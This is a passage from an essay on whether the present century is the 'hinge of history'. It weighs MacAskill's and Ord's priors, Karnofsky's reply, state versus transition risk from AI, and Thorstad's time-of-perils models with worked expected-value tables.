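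Ord's prior also implies that the pivotal event should have happened long ago. He conceded that it gives only a one in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without one, which he said counts against the prior but doesn't quite rule it out. But he never meant it to apply to strength or beauty, where one person's record doesn't stop anyone else from breaking it. He also argues that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, which nobody should be able to learn without looking at the world.

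Much of the disagreement arises because Ord's prior is about a pivotal event, while MacAskill's is about being among the most influential people. Ord's is more relevant to whether AI will settle the long-run future soon, since a lock-in can happen only once, though his exact figures depend on choices that are hard to defend. Even with those figures, Laplace's rule gives only about an even chance that the event will happen within the next twenty centuries.

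### Whether later people will do better

MacAskill's second argument doesn't rely on priors. He asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the world should have spent their money directly or passed it on to people today. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They had few ways to affect the long-run future, and the morality of the time accepted slavery and torture. Nearly everyone now would want them to pass the money on.

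MacAskill thinks the case for passing resources on to later generations still holds for 1920 or 1970, though it is weaker. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of creating future people became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. If knowledge keeps growing, people in the future should be able to do more good with the same resources. Suppose a donor has a 60 per cent chance of making the right decision about a unit of resources, and a successor would have an 80 per cent chance. The donor should then be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to pass the decision on. Generations needn't keep passing decisions on forever, because learning will eventually slow down, and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to improve.

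Mogensen notes a tension between MacAskill's two arguments against the hinge claim. The first relies on the claim's low prior probability, while the second implies that people today are more influential than anyone before them. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so if we treat ourselves as a random sample of them, our chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most one in 100,000. If a low prior counts against the hinge claim, it should also count against the second argument's implication.

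It is also odd that later people would have more influence than the earlier people who shaped the world they inherited. MacAskill's definition allows this because it counts much of what past people achieved through their successors as investment instead of direct spending. The argument therefore depends on the distinction between investment and direct spending, which Mogensen finds unclear. For example, MacAskill doesn't say whether effort to make existing altruists more powerful counts as investment. One natural rule would count anything done for a distant payoff as investment. But people who care most about the far future do almost everything for a distant payoff, so under that rule they could never spend directly and would have no choice to make between spending and investing.

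He also objects that MacAskill looks at the wrong trend. A donor has to compare the value of spending now with the value of investing now. If the two had always been equal, a rise in the value of direct spending throughout history would be no reason to wait.

The argument from knowledge still has force, since people do learn. But passing resources on works only if someone is there to receive them and free to use them. MacAskill treats the annual risk of extinction or lock-in separately from influence, as part of the rate at which a donor should discount the future. So a donor could reject the hinge claim and still spend everything this decade, for fear of having no later chance.

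### Fast growth and a single planet

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways that make it more likely to be influential. He thinks the best evidence is the speed of economic and technological growth, an argument he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Growth like today's can't last, because even at 2 per cent a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10<sup>19</sup> times today's entire world economy for each atom in the galaxy. A fast-growing civilisation also works through possible inventions quickly, so it is more likely to come across one that settles its future.

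But this evidence points to a period much longer than a century. MacAskill says that someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years or so. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, that is 0.1 per cent for each. In 2019 he put the chance that this is the most influential century at 0.1 to 1 per cent, though he called the range very made-up and unstable. Fast growth may also make it harder to help the distant future, because nobody can plan reliably when technology keeps changing.

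Living on one planet is also unusual if humanity eventually spreads to other stars. A single disaster could affect everyone. The population is small compared with what it could become, so any given resource is a larger share of the total. People can also talk to almost anyone else without delay, whereas a message would take four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. MacAskill thinks this should shift people's views considerably towards the hinge claim.

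But he gives reasons not to make too much of the fact that we live on a single planet. Settling other planets would protect best against asteroid impacts, but the annual chance of one is about one in 100 million. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and attributes nearly two thirds of that to misaligned AI, which could follow people to another planet. The single-planet period may also be very long. People might stay mainly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and even a civilisation spread across the inner solar system could send messages across it in about an hour.

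Slower growth would weaken one of these arguments and strengthen the other. In 2020, MacAskill expected growth to slow because of weaker growth in rich countries and falling birth rates. If it does, people will take longer to leave Earth, so living on one planet will do less to distinguish this century from others. But the period of fast growth would be short, so this century would stand out more within it. If AI speeds up growth and space settlement, both periods could end soon. General facts about growth and living on one planet can't settle which of these will happen, so the case for this century has to rest on evidence about AI itself.

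Several other events could also prove more important than anything this century. The 2019 post mentions the formation of a world government whose constitution lasts indefinitely, and the start of settlement in other solar systems, when a few patient people might gain enormous influence over the future with few resources. Either could happen well after 2100.

### Karnofsky's reply to the charge of fishiness

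Karnofsky (2021), in *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*, agrees that the claim sounds suspicious and says this was probably the biggest reason he doubted it for years. He argues that technologies for rapid expansion through a currently empty galaxy could emerge this century, so this century could determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. He defends the claim by arguing that the alternatives are strange too.

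In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky breaks the case into three steps. The first is that a stable digital civilisation could eventually spread across the galaxy. He expects many people to find this plausible given 100,000 years, and even on that timescale we would be among the earliest intelligent life in the galaxy. The second step is that it could happen much sooner. People are used to steady growth, but growth has accelerated over much of history, and it could do so again if technology copied or automated the human work that drives the economy. The Cold Takes series *The Most Important Century*, which opens with a post by Karnofsky, includes an essay on how instant cloning would make the world economy grow explosively. The third step is that the technology needed for such a civilisation could arrive this century.

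The first step is a good answer to the idea that we should expect to live at an ordinary time. Someone alive 100,000 years into a civilisation that lasts ten billion years lives in the first 0.001% of its history. We can discover that our position is unusual by looking around, which weakens the objection that it is suspicious to think so.

But 100,000 years contains a thousand centuries, and the first step gives no reason to pick this one. In its notes on the interview, 80,000 Hours concedes that the most exciting events may be generations away, but says we would still live around the most remarkable time on a cosmic scale. That would be true even if the most remarkable time were the year 2500. The case for this century therefore rests on the later steps, about AI and faster growth, and on lock-in, which Karnofsky himself calls a weak point.

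### What MacAskill now says he got wrong

When 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill in 2025 about his earlier scepticism, he compared two ways of reasoning. He had previously argued from the outside view that we could have lived at any time, so we were very unlikely to live at the crucial one, and that technology had advanced steadily for a century and would probably continue to. Someone taking the inside view instead tries to work out what is driving events and where those causes will lead, even if that means predicting that an old trend will break.

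MacAskill said he had since been informally checking which approach predicted events better, though he wished he had kept a more formal record. He said the inside view, as used by certain people he knows, "just has consistently had the right answer", and gave as examples the early spread of COVID-19, the arrival of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He therefore describes a mistake of method, in which he trusted broad trends too much and arguments about causes too little.

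He also said he had "really changed" his view of how soon human-level AI could arrive. He thinks the evidence is far better than when he formed his old view. AI models do fairly well on tests of machine learning research, and researchers have documented fast growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. He expects the next five to ten years to bring unusually large progress because AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, don't share many of these views.

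These changes affect how much anyone with detailed evidence should rely on the self-sampling calculation, though not the calculation itself. They also undermine his earlier claim that informal arguments about AI deserve hardly more weight than a single clinical trial. But the inside view's good predictions about vaccines and solar panels covered only a few years, while the hinge claim requires a comparison over millions, so they are weak evidence about whether the 2030s will matter more than the 2330s.

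### Does a gradual transition escape the low prior?

MacAskill argues that if superintelligence will soon settle everything, then people today are among the most influential ever. Anyone who rejects this hinge claim must therefore also reject the idea of a decisive window. A gradual transition may seem a safer claim because it spreads influence over a longer period.

Making the period longer raises the prior only slightly, however. If humanity has a million centuries ahead of it, the prior that this one is the most influential is one in a million, and the prior that it falls within a five-century transition that settles everything is five in a million. The 2019 post makes the same point about being in one of the ten most influential times, which is ten times as likely as being in the most influential one but still very unlikely. If we count people instead of centuries, the length of a short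 transition hardly matters. A window of five months and one of five years involve nearly the same people, so the low prior applies equally to a single takeover and to many irreversible decisions made in quick succession.

The problem also applies to a gradual loss of control, if the loss is permanent. Suppose people lost control of their future between 2030 and 2230 and could never regain it. Those alive in that period would have had a chance to prevent the loss, while nobody later would. It would be a striking coincidence that we live in that period, even if people then knew too little to use the chance.

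The low prior probability that this century is the most important one does not count against a gradual transition through a series of correctable changes, because that is a weaker claim. If people in later centuries can revise what this one does, they will have influence too, and our living now is not a suspicious coincidence. AI could still make this century exceptionally important, but this view does not require it to be the most important of all.

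MacAskill thinks defenders of the hinge claim shouldn't settle for calling the present "enormously influential", because if some later time is even more influential, people who want to do the most good should save their resources for it. Greg Lewis, commenting on his post, pointed out that this matters only for times that savings could last until, perhaps the next thousand years.

The claim is much easier to support if this century only has to be the most influential of the next ten. The prior is then one in ten, and a Bayes factor of nine would raise it to one in two. MacAskill replies that fast growth and life on one planet don't favour this century over the next few, and that people in those centuries will know more. He is right about growth and life on one planet, but evidence about AI can distinguish between centuries. This century would be favoured over the 24th if AI systems take over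 most AI research in the 2030s and lock-in then looks likely to follow. If progress stalls for decades, or people keep correcting AI's failures, that would favour a later century.

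## How the timing of risk changes the importance of a century

A 20 per cent risk of catastrophe looks the same to people alive today whether humanity faces it only this century or every century. But this century matters much more if the risk is confined to it, because surviving could then secure a very long future. Survivors of a recurring risk gain little more than another century at the same risk.

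### Risks from waiting and risks from change

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks, which he calls step risks. People face a state risk for as long as they remain in some condition, so it builds up over time. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth by 2030, for example, is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. People face a transition risk once, when they move from one condition to another. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's online reference work, the size of a transition risk doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example.

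If AI poses mainly a transition risk, slowing down helps only if people use the time to make the transition safer. If it poses a state risk, a slow transition could be more dangerous than a fast one. At a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, a five-year transition would carry a total risk of about 5 per cent, and a fifty-year transition about 40 per cent. For the longer transition to be as safe as the shorter one, people would have to cut the annual risk to about 0.1 per cent. Those who expect a series of correctable steps think people can do this by repairing faults along the way.

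In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the two kinds of risk and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The patient faces a small risk that accumulates each day without surgery, and a larger risk all at once from the operation. Bostrom cites a model by Binder (2021) in which people should launch superintelligence when the proportional gain in safety from waiting has fallen to the level of the background risk. Suppose a launch today has an 80 per cent chance of going well, and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.08 percentage points, which even fairly slow progress in alignment could do.

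Bostrom's own model supports much shorter delays because it includes only the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die while waiting. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching superintelligence immediately would raise their life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. This figure is of little use in judging the century's importance for the long-run future, since Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations.

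In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the book, includes an objection based on the Great Filter, which is whatever stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads across its galaxy. If the filter lies ahead of humanity, it may well be something other than AI, because a hostile superintelligence could also spread across the galaxy. The other dangers would then be worse than Bostrom judged. But the filter may equally lie in the past, perhaps because life very rarely begins.

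It is also unclear whether AI is a transition risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the danger didn't end in 1945, and it still rises and falls with international politics. AI could pose a similarly lasting danger if, as Carlsmith suggests, people who survive one critical try go on to build something more powerful. If each of fifty generations of AI carried a 2 per cent risk, the total risk would be about 64 per cent.

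Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment when someone launches superintelligence, but he expects his reasoning to apply to gradual deployment too. The reasoning does apply if gradual deployment eventually leaves humanity much safer, however long that takes. If each advance brings a new danger, the risk from AI is much closer to a state risk, and no century stands out as the one in which humanity has to get through the danger.

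### What surviving one century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much depends on whether the danger ends. He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

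V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting the risk in later centuries. Their chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If they survive, they get the value of this century and the expected value of what follows, which add up to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The expected gain is therefore:

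(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk gains the same amount whether that risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. At 20 per cent, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. At 2 per cent, halving it adds only one point, but survival is worth fifty centuries. The gain in both cases is half a century's value. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century's value.

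Reducing existential risk would still be an enormous good, but Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, disputes the stronger claim that it is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. He argues that people who think the risk is very high have less reason to believe this claim, although they are often the ones who make it. If humanity will probably die out soon anyway, each catastrophe it avoids gives it less extra time.

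More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If an action today permanently cut a risk of 20 per cent per century by one tenth, it would be worth about half a century. A permanent cut of nine tenths would be worth 45 centuries. Later centuries might also be more valuable than this one, with more people living better lives. Thorstad considers a case in which the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as the present one, and the hundredth is worth ten thousand times as much. Even then, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth this century is worth less than five times as much as the present century. The gain becomes vast only if the risk is already very low.

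The result is much larger if there is a time of perils. Thorstad assumes that the risk stays at 20 per cent for some number of centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life at the present value.

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 5 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
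|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **0.1%** | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| **0.01%** | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

If the danger never ended, the same action would be worth 0.1 centuries. If the danger ended with this century and the later risk were 0.01 per cent, the action would be worth about 200 centuries. Acting now is therefore very valuable only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. A decisive window would easily meet the first condition, but it would meet the second only if something about its outcome kept humanity safe.

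### What could end the danger

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. People who believe risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will probably be even more powerful. They therefore need to explain why the risk will fall so much.

One explanation is that humanity will grow wiser, perhaps by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so a united world would care about at most 20 times as many people as one of these countries does now. He thinks the time of perils hypothesis needs a far greater change. But he considers only how much a united world would care about existential risk. It would also have no rivals to fight or race against, which could make it much safer even if it cared no more than governments do now.

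Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic explanation. As societies get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Faster growth raises the risk in the near term but could improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the dangerous period. Thorstad says this is probably the best argument for a time of perils, but objects that the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from technology rather than consumption. Countries also have an incentive to leave the cost of global safety to others. And safety research can create new dangers. For example, anyone who learned to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

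The remaining explanation, and the most relevant to AI, is that an advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every existential risk, much like Bostrom's singleton. Thorstad sets this argument aside because it raises too many questions for one paper, so his doubts about wisdom and wealth don't refute it. However, the entity would have to keep the risk very low for thousands of centuries, so it would need to be about as permanent as the institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. Anyone who relies on AI to end the danger this way therefore has to care a great deal about whose values the entity would preserve.

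Defenders can also reply that they needn't be confident that the danger will end. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of the most favourable case in the table, where cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20 per cent forever. The cut is then worth about 16 centuries on average, or about 160 times its value if the danger were certain to continue. This is a strong reply to Thorstad unless the chance of the favourable case is tiny. At one in 100,000, that case would add less than 0.002 centuries. The value of acting now therefore depends heavily on how plausible a lasting end to the danger is, and much less on how high the risk is this century.

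### Which century settles the future?

Thorstad's model treats every catastrophe as extinction, so it leaves out cases in which humanity survives but one group or set of values takes permanent control. A second model, with invented numbers for illustration, can include them. In this model, h is the chance that a given century settles the long-run future, for good or ill, if earlier centuries have left it open. The table shows how likely each of the next three centuries is to be the one that settles it.

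| Assumption about h | This century | Next century | The century after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% in every century** | 10% | 9% | 8.1% |
| **60% now and 10% afterwards** | 60% | 4% | 3.6% |
| **5% now, 60% next century and 10% afterwards** | 5% | 57% | 3.8% |

When h is always 10 per cent, this century is more likely than any other to settle the future, but only because it comes first. A later century can settle it only if the future is still open by then. There is still a 90 per cent chance that this century doesn't settle the future, so saying that it is the most likely century to do so is a much weaker claim than saying that it probably will.

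When h is 60 per cent this century, no later century can matter as much, because there is only a 40 per cent chance that anything will be left to settle. The last row describes a decisive window that opens after 2100, which would probably make the next century the pivotal one.

The model so far assumes that every settlement lasts forever. If later people instead had an even chance of reversing it in each century, only one settlement in 1,024, or about 0.1 per cent, would last ten centuries. Even if this century had a 60 per cent chance of settling the future, the chance that it did so for the next thousand years would be only about 0.06 per cent. For a settlement to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the chance of reversal would have to be no more than about one in 14,000 per century. The lock-in view therefore depends on something very like Thorstad's low later risk, because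 this century can fix the distant future only if later centuries are very unlikely to reverse the settlement.

Extinction is irreversible, so if ten of the 60 percentage points came from the chance of extinction, there would still be just over a 10 per cent chance that this century's outcome held ten centuries later. The model may also exaggerate how much a reversal undoes. A country that overthrows a dictator often keeps the borders, buildings and debts he left behind, and these still affect what its people can do.

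### What each position implies

Whether a century counts as the hinge of history also depends on the definition. *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?* (Roussos, Adler and colleagues, 2025) examines six definitions and proposes another. Its criteria are whether a definition gives human agency a central place, helps people make decisions and has implications for how they use resources. None fully meets all three. The table below uses the narrower idea of pivotality, which leaves aside how much anyone can do about the outcome.

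| Position | How the risk falls over time | When this century would be pivotal | What would most weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisive window** | One transition, with most of the risk in months or a few years | The window opens before 2100 and its outcome lasts | Evidence that the window will come later, or that further dangers will follow it |
| **Many decisions in a few years** | Several transitions close together | At least one very important decision becomes permanent before 2100 | Evidence that people can revisit the most important decisions |
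| **Gradual change that nobody can undo** | A risk that builds up over decades | The last realistic chance to turn back comes before 2100 | Evidence that people can still recover much later |
| **Correctable series** | Repeated failures that people repair | The repairs fail, or this century fixes something that later people can't change | The position itself, since it leaves later centuries free to change course |

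A gradual transition can make a single century pivotal. Suppose a transition runs from 2040 to 2090 and has a 60 per cent chance of settling the future, at a steady rate of about 1.8 per cent a year. No year stands out, but the century is as likely to settle the future as it would be if the whole 60 per cent chance fell in one month of 2040.

If the same transition ran from 2075 to 2125 instead, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that it settled the future this century and about a 23 per cent chance that it did so in the next. The transition would be just as important, but an arbitrary calendar boundary would split it between two centuries.

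Small changes in when the danger begins may also matter little for what people should do. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers. It assumes that a time of perils begins abruptly, but acknowledges that the danger might rise gradually. Starting the period immediately rather than 15 years later made essentially no difference to the value of science under superforecasters' estimate of the danger, and lowered it by about 5 per cent under a higher estimate. This supports preparing for AI without settling on an exact date, although a different model might be more sensitive to timing.

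The view that a few years will bring many irreversible decisions doesn't require any one of them to be very likely to become permanent. If each of ten decisions had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent, the chance that at least one did would be about 65 per cent. The hurried pace that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts could raise the chance for each. However, the decisions are not equally important, so counting them could exaggerate how much this century settles.

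The claim that this century is pivotal is weaker if later people can correct all of the century's changes than if progress is slow, because even a very eventful century would then leave the long-run future open. But a century of mostly correctable changes could still be pivotal if it created or destroyed the institutions that let later people correct mistakes.

Two equally pivotal centuries can also give people very different amounts of influence. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord argues that gradual progress would make the danger easier to see. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but closer to the threshold they could look at what existing systems do. He thinks leaders, even those of the United States and China, might then agree not to build superintelligence if they believed their own families and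 countries were at risk. This advantage of a gradual path depends on the danger being visible in particular systems. The harms Kasirzadeh describes might never provide such a clear warning, because each would look like an ordinary problem with an ordinary cause.
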